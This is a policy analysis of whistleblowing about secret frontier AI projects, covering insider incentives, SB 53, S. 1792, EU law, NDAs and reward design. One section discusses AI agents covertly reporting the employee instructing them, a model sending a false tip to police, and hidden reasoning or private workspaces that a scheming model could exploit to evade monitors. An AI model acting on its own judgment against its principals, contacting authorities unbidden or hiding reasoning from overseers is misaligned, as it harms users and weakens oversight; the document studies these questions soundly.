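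Belief in a company's mission could make an employee either less or more likely to report a secret project. An employee who thinks the world will be safer if her company reaches powerful AI before its rivals may think that reporting to a regulator would help those rivals. She would then have much the same reason to stay silent as a loyal worker on the Manhattan Project. But someone who joined because the company promised to be careful may be the first to object when it breaks that promise. The way managers explain a secret project to their staff could therefore affect the chance that someone reports it as much as the project's size does. These effects would also make colleagues' decisions more alike, as in the example of the ten projects.

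AI staff may have more to lose than most whistleblowers. Beri and Baker point to the industry's very high pay, citing a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. They also describe the industry as tight-knit, so a whistleblower could lose friends as well as job prospects. But gossip spreads quickly in a small community, and the people who know about a project may include former colleagues and staff at competing laboratories.

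Automation could reduce the number of witnesses further. If AI systems take over most of the work on a secret project and its team shrinks from 50 people to ten, the yearly chance of a report falls from 5% to 1%. To bring it back to 5%, each remaining person would have to be five times as likely to report. They may also understand less about what is happening, because they see summaries of the work they used to do themselves.

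### Letting AI systems report misconduct

*AIs as Whistleblowers*, a Substack essay, proposes that AI systems inside AI companies should be able to report misconduct, such as theft, sabotage or a breach of the company's safety rules. Companies would train models that already do research or monitoring to report what they come across, rather than build special systems.

In one of the essay's examples, an AI agent is improving the software used for training and opens a file that lists who can access the company's computers. It finds that an outside account can reach unreleased models, and that the employee instructing it granted this access and switched off the security alerts. The agent sends the evidence to the company's whistleblowing channel without telling the employee, since an ordinary warning would have alerted the person responsible.

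The essay includes draft rules for such decisions. The model should consider how likely and how serious the misconduct is, whether it lacks context that a human would have, and whether investigating would tip off the wrongdoer. If it notices that someone has removed three safety tests, for instance, it should check for an innocent explanation before reporting. Two senior engineers may have approved the change and replaced the old tests with better ones.

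False alarms are a serious obstacle. Suppose AI systems carry out a million tasks in a year, ten of which involve misconduct. If the systems report 90% of the real cases and wrongly report only 0.1% of the innocent ones, reviewers will receive nine true reports and about 1,000 false ones. A model can also contact an authority when nobody wants it to, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to a system card quoted in the essay, Anthropic treats whistleblowing by its models as unintended behaviour and advises against giving them both powerful tools and information that could look like evidence of serious wrongdoing.

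The proposal could also weaken other safeguards. To avoid alerting a suspect, a model would need a private workspace and perhaps a way to hide some of its reasoning from the user. A model with its own goals could use the same privacy to scheme, so the essay proposes letting the company's monitors see both the workspace and the hidden reasoning. Those monitors might then catch the misconduct anyway, but the essay argues that a separate safeguard would still be useful because a monitoring system or the team that runs it could be compromised. The essay also acknowledges that colleagues could plant evidence to damage each other, and that staff might trust each other less if they knew their AI tools could report them.

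The biggest difficulty for a watchdog looking for secret research is that the company controls both the AI model and the channel it reports through. Managers hiding a project can train the model not to mention it, or ignore the model's reports. A direct channel to a regulator would stop managers from ignoring the reports, but it could expose trade secrets and, if the reports were unreliable, lead to unwarranted investigations. Companies have little commercial reason to set up such a channel, and the essay suggests that the law may have to require it.

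A thousand copies of one model would not count as a thousand independent witnesses, because they share the same training. If one copy fails to recognise or report a problem, the others probably will too. A company that used models from several developers would have more independent witnesses, but it would have to give its competitors' systems access to its most sensitive work.

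## Deciding what may be reported, to whom, and with what protection

Before lawmakers encourage insiders to report, they have to decide which secrets insiders should reveal and to whom. The public may benefit from learning that a company has a dangerous model, but posting the model itself online may help a thief or a terrorist.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AGI

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, argued against secrecy in a 2025 essay, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. By AGI (artificial general intelligence) he means an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that a new frontier ability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it. If AI now advances twice as fast as it did until late 2025, as METR estimated, a six-month delay now hides about as much progress as a year's delay did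 before.

Kokotajlo expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer than that, because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government that might shut them down. Secrecy would also become easier as AI took over much of the research. A few dozen employees would have to judge whether the system was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Nobody else could correct that group's mistakes, and even if it made none, its members would control a system powerful enough to help them take over the government.

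He once favoured secrecy because he thought announcing a breakthrough would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind after concluding that they would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out through spying. He notes that the Soviet Union found out about the Manhattan Project even though it was kept hidden from Congress.

*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to develop AI more slowly, and that OpenAI paused training of its strongest models. If companies can choose to slow down, news of a rival's breakthrough could lead them to speed up again, so announcing breakthroughs may do more harm than Kokotajlo thought. But a company also has little reason to keep such a pledge if it cannot see whether its competitors are keeping theirs.

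Kokotajlo proposes a compromise between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Companies would keep the weights private, but they would publish their internal models' test scores and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use. They would also publish a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe, and let employees criticise it publicly without prior approval. He accepts that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety case and studying the models.

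One reader replied that openness would not spread power, because whoever sets the system's goals before it is finished would still hold it. The reader added that if the developers told the president, he would probably take that power for himself. Even if this is right, outside researchers could find faults that the developers missed.

### What companies have good reason to hide

A trade secret is information that has economic value because a company makes reasonable efforts to keep it secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a company could hire a competitor's engineer, receive the competitor's weights and training methods, and call the disclosure whistleblowing. Developers would then have less reason to pay for research. Publishing details of a dangerous ability could also help criminals or foreign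 governments reproduce it.

These arguments do not justify hiding everything about a model. An insider can report that a model exists, what it did in a safety test and whether managers ignored the result without handing over its weights. Deciding what to report is harder when describing the finding is itself dangerous.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*. The agency wanted to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found. On 5 December they published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which announced no pause. The companies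 said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, they had restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure but against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She wrote that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

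Publishing a working attack on an encryption system at once would give it to criminals before banks and software makers could replace the system. But if the attack were kept secret indefinitely, those companies would keep using the weak system, and somebody else might find the same flaw. Security researchers usually report ordinary software bugs to the people who can fix them, then publish later. The same approach could work here, although replacing a widely used form of encryption can take years.

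Even a short announcement that a particular system has a flaw carries some risk, because it tells attackers where to look. A watchdog could still ask when the companies plan to publish and whether they have told the people who maintain the affected systems, without learning how any attack works.

The NSA also has a conflict of interest in judging what should stay secret. It protects American communications but also breaks foreign ones, so it may sometimes prefer that a security flaw go unrepaired. An employee who believed this was happening would need an official outside the agency to report it to.

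### Reporting to a cleared authority

A common compromise is to let insiders report to a cleared authority, a government office whose staff are allowed to see secret information and can store it safely. The insider gives that office the full details without disclosing anything to the public. The office can then question the company, order changes if it has the power, or publish a warning that leaves out the dangerous parts.

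Since 2016, the US Defend Trade Secrets Act has given people immunity for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An engineer who reports a model that is dangerous but legal may therefore have no immunity. LawAI recommends that any federal AI whistleblower law also set up a hotline or name an office to receive reports, so that insiders know where to go and companies know that someone will handle their secrets properly.

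The compromise fails if the authority is involved in the secret. Kokotajlo expects AGI developers to tell the president early and present the project as vital to national security. He predicts that if an employee later reported it to the White House, the president's first thought would be "Traitor!" The employee would need a recipient outside the executive branch, such as Congress. But each additional permitted recipient increases the risk of a leak, and Congress has 535 voting members, most of whose offices have little practice in protecting a company's most valuable files.

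### Why protecting only reports of lawbreaking is not enough

Most secret AI research is legal, so a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct does not cover much of what a watchdog wants to know. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) describe a company whose safety tests show that its new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to compete, the company adds safeguards that its employees think anyone could get around, misdescribes the test results in public and releases the model. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster. But an employee who reported it beforehand could not be sure that the company had broken any law, and she might have no legal claim if it fired her.

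The employee's position is even weaker if the company never releases the model, because the company has then made no promise to customers and, in most American states, has no duty to disclose the model to anyone.

Illinois already protects employees who report activity by their employer that they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, and federal employees have similar protection. Because the danger must be specific, such laws don't cover every general worry about AI. In October 2026, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose catastrophic or existential risks, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An employee who merely repeated this warning to a regulator would not have identified a specific danger, but one who reported that a particular model had disabled its monitoring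 probably would have.

This standard also has a drawback for watchdogs. Bullock and Arnold expect it to exclude reports about highly speculative future harms, and some concerns about secret AGI are of that kind.

### Three laws and a bill

In California, Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry, and SB 53 added clauses for AI companies. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The proposed federal law is S. 1792, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act.

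| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California Labor Code 1102.5** | Employees | Violations of any federal, state or local law | Government agencies, or people inside the company with authority to act | Damages such as lost pay, legal fees, and a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation |
| **California's SB 53** | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial dangers from catastrophic risks, and violations of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority to act | Court orders to stop retaliation, and legal fees |
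| **EU directive and AI Act** | Employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, trainees and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | The company or a public authority; the public in some circumstances | Interim protection and full compensation under national law |
| **S. 1792 (not enacted)** | Current and former employees and independent contractors | AI-related violations of federal law, failures to respond to dangers, and security flaws that could allow theft | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or people inside the company with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages and legal costs |

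SB 53 covers lawful but dangerous conduct only in extreme cases. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident and through one of a few listed causes. A model that offers terrorists expert help with conventional explosives, an example LawAI gave when writing about an earlier draft, would still fall outside the final list, however many people it could kill.

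SB 53 also protects few of the people who might know about a secret model. Late amendments narrowed the group it covers, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Suppose 1,000 employees know about an internal model and 40 of them manage its risks. SB 53 covers those 40. The engineers who trained the model and the accountants who paid for its chips must rely on section 1102.5, which protects them only if they have reasonable cause to believe that someone broke a law.

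European law protects the widest group of people, but it covers lawful but dangerous research only indirectly, because a report has to concern a breach of the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a dangerous test result could be a breach. If a company uses a model only internally, an insider is as unsure as the regulator whether the Act applies.

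The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S. 1792) would protect reports of danger more broadly than SB 53, because it sets no minimum number of deaths and has no list of causes. But it would protect a report only if the company had failed "to appropriately respond" to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), two nonprofits that work on AI risk and whistleblowing argue for removing these words. No other federal whistleblower law contains them, it is unclear what counts as an appropriate response, and a company could cite almost any action, however superficial, in its defence.

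The problem may be somewhat smaller than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the bill also protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation. An employee would be protected if she could show good grounds for thinking the response inadequate, even if a court later found it sufficient. But she would still have to judge the response before reporting, and a junior employee may not know what her managers did after they read a test result.

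The bill would also protect only reports to regulatory and law enforcement agencies, the attorney general and Congress, so a whistleblower could lose protection by choosing the wrong recipient. CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced models, would probably understand a report about a dangerous model better than any of them, but it is not a regulator, so a company could argue that a report to it is not protected. Reports to journalists or private watchdogs would have no protection. Gitau and colleagues want to protect public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. The EU directive already has similar exceptions, including one that lets a whistleblower go public if the authorities take no appropriate action, usually within three months.

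### Proving retaliation and repairing the damage

Protection is of little use to employees who cannot prove why they lost their jobs. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns, but she disputes this, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

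S. 1792 and both California laws therefore require the employee to show only that her report contributed to the dismissal. To escape liability, the employer must then present strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Gitau and colleagues would also presume retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, unless the employer proves otherwise. California already has such a presumption for section 1102.5.

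An AI researcher who wins her claim may still not recover all she lost, because much of her pay may be in shares. Suppose she loses a year's salary of $300,000 and $1 million in shares. Double back pay on her salary alone would be $600,000, less than half of the $1.3 million she lost. S. 1792 would also allow other damages, but Gitau and colleagues note that courts have not settled whether employees can recover unvested shares, which they have not yet earned the right to keep. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to mention shares explicitly.

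They also want it to cover threats to a whistleblower's immigration status, since someone whose visa depends on their employer could lose the right to stay in the country along with the job. They propose fining companies that retaliate up to 1% of worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $50 million, compared with $10,000 per violation under section 1102.5.

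### What happened to S. 1792

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S. 1792) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and soon afterwards 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office. Bullock and Arnold thought the bill as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, and in mid-2025 industry had offered no substantial opposition.

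In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which skips the usual debate and vote but can be blocked by a single senator's objection. The attempt failed, and the bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Lau and colleagues reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that September. Grassley's bill may have been one of them.

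The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses. Supporters of S. 1792 would then have to reintroduce it. Its prospects may improve, since Democrats will control both chambers and say they want to investigate AI companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new bill could also include the amendments that Gitau and colleagues propose.

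Congress could also weaken existing protection. In October 2026 Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would override some state AI laws, including SB 53. After critics objected, the company said it would revise that part. If a federal law replaced SB 53 without keeping its whistleblower clauses or adding its own, safety staff in California would have only section 1102.5 and would lose their protection for reporting catastrophic risks that break no law.

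### Non-disclosure agreements

A company can discourage reports without firing anyone if its employees have signed a contract that seems to forbid reporting. A non-disclosure agreement bars them from sharing confidential information, while a non-disparagement agreement bars them from criticising the company, even based on public facts.

In 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign broad agreements of both kinds or lose their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Sayidali and colleagues recount that Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although nearly $2 million of his equity was at stake. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce them.

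In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns and that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Lawyers for OpenAI employees also wrote to the SEC, arguing that the agreements broke its rules.

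American courts sometimes refuse to enforce such agreements against genuine whistleblowers, but few employees can predict what a court will do. An employee who risks a lawsuit by reporting may stay silent even if she would probably win. Her colleagues have often signed the same contract, so one clause can make reports less likely across the whole company.

S. 1792 would make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable. But a company could still include such a clause, and an employee who didn't know about the law might obey the clause. Gitau and colleagues therefore want to forbid employers from impeding reports, as an SEC rule already does for reports of securities violations. Section 1102.5 and SB 53 also prohibit company rules that stop employees from making reports that those laws protect.

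None of these American measures would have fully solved Kokotajlo's problem, because they protect reports to officials and inside the company, while the agreement he refused would have stopped him from criticising OpenAI in public.

### The New York Attorney General's portal

In 2026 the New York Attorney General opened a portal for whistleblowers, but their protection from retaliation has to come from a statute. New York's statute, Section 740 of the Labor Law, is fairly broad. It covers current and former employees and many independent contractors who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer worried about a lawful but dangerous model may therefore have better protection in New York than in California.

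Once the RAISE Act takes effect, insiders who report that a developer has concealed a model in violation of the Act will send their reports to the office that can sue the developer.

### An evaluator who discovers an undisclosed model

Suppose a California firm has a written agreement with a large AI developer to test one of its models. An employee of the firm notices in the test logs that the developer uses a second, more capable model to write its training code. She learns that the developer left this second model out of the risk summaries it must send to the state, and she reports this to California's attorney general. The developer ends the agreement, and the firm fires her.

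Section 1102.5 would probably protect her against her own firm, because she is an employee, she told a government agency, and she had reason to believe the developer had broken SB 53. But she would have no claim against the developer, which never employed her, and the firm could not use the statute to recover the work it lost.

The whistleblower clauses of SB 53 would not help her, because they cover only the developer's own employees. Her job is to assess the risks of the developer's models, but she works for another company. SB 53 still matters to her case, because without its reporting duties she might have had no violation to report under section 1102.5.

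She would have the strongest position if she and her firm worked in France and she reported to a European authority. The EU directive covers people who work for a company's contractors and suppliers, and it treats cancelling a contract as a form of retaliation. It also protects the organisation a whistleblower works for, so the firm could have a claim too. But she would need reasonable grounds to believe that leaving out the model breached the AI Act. That would be difficult because it is uncertain how the Act applies to internal models.

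Her first obstacle under S. 1792 would be that the developer broke a state law, and the only violations the bill covers are of federal law. To be protected, she would instead have to believe, on reasonable grounds, that the model posed a substantial and specific danger and that the developer had not responded properly. If she knew only that the model existed, she would probably have no protection.

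If she had also seen the model fail a serious safety test and reported it, she could probably bring a claim under the bill against the evaluation firm if it punished her. The bill forbids any employer to punish its own workers for reporting an AI violation, and it does not require the violation to be the employer's. However, Gitau and colleagues conclude that an evaluator in her position is not a "covered individual" in relation to the developer, so the developer could end the agreement without breaking the law.

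Some of these results would reverse if the developer had hired her directly as an independent contractor. S. 1792 would then protect her against the developer, but section 1102.5 would no longer cover her because she would not be an employee.

Gitau and colleagues would amend S. 1792 to cover anyone with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement, and to bind any company that can influence that person's work through a contract. They cite the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. Officials read that law so narrowly that they dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the person worked for a private subsidiary. Congress explicitly added subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the law also covered contractors' employees.

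## Setting the size and form of a whistleblower reward

A whistleblower who wins a retaliation case gets back, at best, roughly what she lost. A reward could leave her better off than if she had kept quiet, but only if it is large enough and she has a reasonable chance of receiving it.

### What a reward is worth to an insider

An insider who cares only about money gains from reporting if *p* × *s* × *F* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that she gets paid, *s* is her share of the fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *C* is what reporting would cost her.

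Suppose an AI researcher expects to lose $2 million in pay and shares if she reports. If she has a 10% chance of receiving 30% of the fine, the fine must exceed about $67 million for her expected reward to be greater than her loss. California's SB 53 pays no rewards, but if it paid 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million, her expected reward at the same odds would be only $30,000.

Giving her the entire fine would lower the fine needed from $67 million to $20 million. Keeping her share at 30% but raising her chance of payment from 10% to 50% would lower it to about $13 million. A competent office that acts on good tips may therefore do more for her than a generous percentage. It would also reduce her risk, which the formula ignores. Many people would prefer a certain $500,000 to a 10% chance of $6 million, especially if they had to wait years for the larger sum.

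Reporting harms some whistleblowers more than others. Givati (2017), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, lists social ostracism, worse job prospects and damage to health as harms. He expects young employees of a start-up to need larger rewards than car workers who are about to retire. Beri and Baker report that Aaron Kesselheim and his colleagues found stress-related problems, such as insomnia and panic attacks, in 13 of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers.

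A watchdog needs only one good report, so it does not have to pay enough to persuade the best-paid researcher. An accountant who stood to lose $200,000 would report for 30% of a $7 million fine, given the same 10% chance of payment. She may know less about the model, but she could still reveal that the company bought the chips to train it.

Most known whistleblowers also had moral reasons to report, which lowers the reward they need. If the researcher would give up $1.5 million to speak out, the reward has to cover only the other $500,000, and a fine of about $17 million is enough. But she may care more about stopping the project than about speaking out. If she thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will act, she would give up only $150,000, and the fine must exceed about $62 million.

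### How large the reward should be

A government also has to consider how rewards affect companies. Givati found that the smallest reward that would deter violations depends on how much the violator gains, how much the whistleblower personally stands to lose, and how likely a report is to succeed.

The gain from a violation matters only relative to the fine. If a company would gain $10 million by hiding a model and the fine is $100 million, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter it. If the fine is only $20 million, the chance must be 50%, so the government needs many more insiders to be willing to report. Minor violations usually carry lower fines, so they can require larger rewards than serious ones. If a company gains $10 million from a violation with a maximum fine of $1 million, no reward will make the fine a deterrent, because the company would profit even if someone were certain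 to report.

False reports weaken deterrence because obeying the law saves companies less if honest ones are often fined too. Givati concludes that the government should respond to this risk by raising the reward, since the reward brings in more true reports than false ones. *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud* adds that larger rewards require tougher penalties for lying and courts that can tell true reports from false ones. Its model implies that rewards would not work in countries with weak institutions.

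Beri and Baker use Givati's work to argue that AI whistleblowers should receive more than the 10 to 30% common in American finance, because they give up unusually lucrative careers. But an earlier Givati paper, *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016), found that as whistleblowers stand to lose more, the best reward rises over part of the range and falls over the rest. One plausible reason is that when the loss is very large, the government would have to pay more than the extra deterrence is worth. It might do better to hire investigators, although Givati found that rewards are the better choice when the risk of false reports is small.

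The reward should also be smaller than the fine. Beri and Baker point out that a company and an employee could otherwise break the law together, pay the fine, collect the reward and split the profit. With a fine of $1 million and a reward of $5 million, they would make $4 million. This rule creates a problem for California, where a reward below the maximum fine for a single violation would be too small to persuade someone who cares only about money and stands to lose $2 million by reporting.

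### Whether payment crowds out conscience

Offering money could put off people who would have reported for moral reasons, an effect economists call crowding out. Would-be whistleblowers may not want to profit from harming their colleagues, or may fear that others will think they reported for the money.

According to Beri and Baker, Niklas Wallmeier's 2023 review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing, but that the evidence is mixed on whether they crowd out other motives. In one of the more encouraging experiments, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (*Motivating Whistleblowers*, 2017) found that rewards made laboratory participants significantly more likely to report, without substantially weakening the effect of expecting other people's approval or disapproval.

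A field experiment in Afghanistan had a more worrying result. Fiorin (2023), in *Reporting peers' wrongdoing*, asked education ministry employees to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance and offered some of them money. He also gave some employees examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, and promised others that the government would never see their reports.

| What employees believed about their reports | Reported absence without payment | Reported absence when offered payment |
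|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might be punished | 15% | 10% |
| The government would not see the reports | 6% | 12% |

Payment doubled reporting when a report could do no harm, but cut reporting by a third when a report could do harm. A report about a secret AI project resembles the second case, since colleagues could lose their jobs. If 50 people know about a project and a reward cuts each person's yearly chance of reporting from 0.15% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report in a year falls from 7.2% to 4.9%.

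But an AI insider would be reporting a wealthy company more than an individual colleague, and might receive millions of dollars. Fiorin's result is therefore only weak evidence that a large reward would backfire, though it is a reason to test how AI workers react to a proposed reward before enacting it. Letting whistleblowers give the money to charity might reassure some of them, but their colleagues could still suspect their motives.

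### Percentage rewards at the SEC

The best-known model is the programme Congress created for the SEC in 2010. If original information from a whistleblower leads to more than $1 million in penalties and repaid profits, the SEC must pay the whistleblower 10 to 30% of what it collects. The money comes from a fund that violators finance. If a 30% award would be $5 million or less, the SEC presumes that the whistleblower should receive the full 30%, unless there is a reason to pay less.

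The reward percentage depends mainly on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. Whistleblowers can earn more if they report inside their company first, and less if they delayed or took part in the wrongdoing. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) records eight reductions for delay that year and four for involvement. Without a penalty for delay, an insider might wait for the violation to grow, since a larger fine would mean a larger reward.

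None of these factors matches the three in Givati's model. For example, the SEC does not pay more to someone who gave up a larger salary. Adjusting for salary would be hard to administer, but without it the percentage may be too low for an AI researcher even if it is high enough for a bookkeeper.

The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal year 2025 and denied awards to 275 others, so about 15% of these decisions went in the whistleblower's favour. That is only a rough guide to *p*, because some applicants had no real connection to the case and many people who send tips never reach this stage. Even a whistleblower who gives useful help can receive nothing. In one 2025 case, an insider explained complicated transactions, identified key witnesses and saved the staff a lot of time, but the SEC paid no award because it had collected no money when it made its decision.

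Annual award totals vary widely. National Law Review's *Fewer Cases, Sharper Focus* (2026) gives about $600 million for 2023, $255 million for 2024, $60 million for 2025 and more than $158 million, shared by 65 people, for 2026. The pool for future awards is shrinking. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026. After adjustments for money that other cases had already covered, this was about 68% less than the year before, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). An AI programme built on the same model would also pay less whenever a government chose to bring fewer cases, even if insiders' information was just as good.

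The SEC's whistleblower programme has helped generate more than $6 billion in penalties over a decade, according to *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. That figure includes penalties for some violations that the SEC would have found anyway, so studies of changes in behaviour are better evidence of the programme's effect. The brief cites research suggesting that the programme has reduced fraud in financial reports, deterred insider trading and led companies to improve their compliance, but it calls these results tentative because few researchers have studied the question.

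Companies have long worried that rewards would lead employees to bypass internal reporting. In fiscal 2021, three-quarters of the SEC's whistleblowers had tried internal channels first. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* describes a model in which most employees stop reporting internally once the outside reward passes a certain size. This could be harmful at an AI company, where a manager who hears about a dangerous model could shut it down the same day, while a regulator might need months.

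### Private suits and early payments

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue on the US government's behalf when someone has cheated it out of money. Successful whistleblowers usually receive 15 to 25% of what the government recovers. They do not have to wait for an agency to bring a case, which helps if officials are slow or uninterested.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed at least twice as large a share of corporate frauds in industries where the Act offers them a reward as in other industries. This suggests that money matters, although those industries may differ in other ways, such as how closely the government already watches its suppliers. But according to Beri and Baker, the 26 whistleblowers in Kesselheim's study were motivated mainly by integrity, justice and altruism, even though all had filed suits that entitled them to a reward.

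For secret AI research, the Act's main limitation is that public money must be at stake. National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export Violations* lists fraud in government contracts and evasion of tariffs among the cases the Act covers. A company that trains a secret model with its own money has not cheated the government. The Act might apply if the company held a federal contract that required it to declare all its advanced models and it falsely certified that it had. Governments could therefore use purchasing contracts to create a reward without passing a new AI law, but the reward would cover only companies that want their business.

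The Justice Department began a different kind of scheme on 20 October 2026. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 when a tip leads to criminal charges, so whistleblowers do not have to wait for a conviction or a fine. The Treasury is providing $25 million, enough for more than 800 payments at the top rate if all of it went to whistleblowers. The scheme's first term is three years, according to A&O Shearman's *DOJ Launches Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program Offering Up-Front Rewards At Charging Stage* (2026). People who helped plan the crime or knowingly profited from it usually cannot claim a reward.

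The scheme covers fraud against health programmes and several federal departments, so a report about a secret AI model would not normally qualify. Its top payment is $30,000, the same amount the researcher could expect on average from a share of California's maximum fine. That amount would not persuade her to report if she had $2 million to lose. But a clerk who has already decided to change jobs may have very little to lose, and a quick payment could cover a lawyer's first bills. Recipients can still claim larger awards from other programmes later, so the early payment need not replace a percentage-based reward.

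### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

The closest proposal to a reward for exposing secret AI projects concerns the chips they use. The *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, which the US Senate passed on 20 May 2026, would pay people who report violations of American export controls to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces those controls.

**Eligibility.** Any individual can qualify, including a foreigner, which matters because most export violations happen abroad. The information must come from the person's own knowledge or analysis, be new to the department and reach it without an official asking for it. An outsider could qualify by using shipping records to work out where some chips went. IAPS gives the example of a firm that took apart a Huawei chip and discovered that TSMC had made it. TSMC may face a $1 billion fine, so the maximum reward would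 have been $300 million. But the bill defines a whistleblower as one or more individuals, so the firm's analysts might have had to claim the reward instead of the firm. A private AI watchdog would have the same problem.

**Reports.** The department would have to open a secure website within 120 days of the bill becoming law. People could also report anonymously, for example through a lawyer, though they might have to identify themselves to collect an award. Officials would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. They would then update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. (The summary in Senator Mark Warner's office's *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026) gives 30 days, but the text that the Senate passed has 90.)

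An award would be 10 to 30% of the fine collected, depending on how accurate, relevant, timely and useful the information was. People who report jointly would split it equally. IAPS described a minimum penalty of $1 million, as at the SEC, but the text that passed has no minimum. That text provides only that the department "may" pay, so a whistleblower would have no clear right to an award. By contrast, Congress made tax whistleblowers' rewards mandatory in 2006 and let them appeal, as Givati explains.

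As worded, the bill also might not reward tips that lead to seized chips but no fine. It says the programme should reward information that leads to fines or forfeited property, but it allows awards only for fines and bases their size only on fines. If officials seized $50 million of smuggled servers and the smuggler paid no fine, the person who reported the shipment might get nothing.

The bill denies awards to federal employees acting within their duties and to people on certain sanctions lists. It also bars awards for information obtained through a crime or through certain jobs in compliance, internal audit or accounting. People in these jobs may be the first to see that a company's records do not match its chips, but they already have a duty to act on such problems, and the prospect of a reward might lead them not to raise the problems at work.

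They could still claim a reward if they had told their supervisor or a senior compliance or legal officer at least 120 days earlier, if the company was obstructing an investigation, or if reporting was necessary to prevent significant financial harm. The last exception does not mention harm to national security, even though protecting national security is the bill's stated purpose. As written, all three exceptions also apply to information obtained through crime. IAPS suggested narrowing them, but the passed text did not do so. The text also does not specifically exclude someone who helped with the smuggling, whereas the Justice Department's scheme would.

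Employers would be forbidden to punish whistleblowers, who could sue for reinstatement and double back pay. Fines from cases that depended on a whistleblower would go into a fund for awards and the programme's running costs. Once all outstanding awards were paid, the department could spend the remaining money on enforcement, and any surplus at the end of the year would go to the Treasury. IAPS objects that an agency that can spend its fines on enforcement has a reason to seek unjust fines. It would limit the fund to awards and the programme's basic costs.

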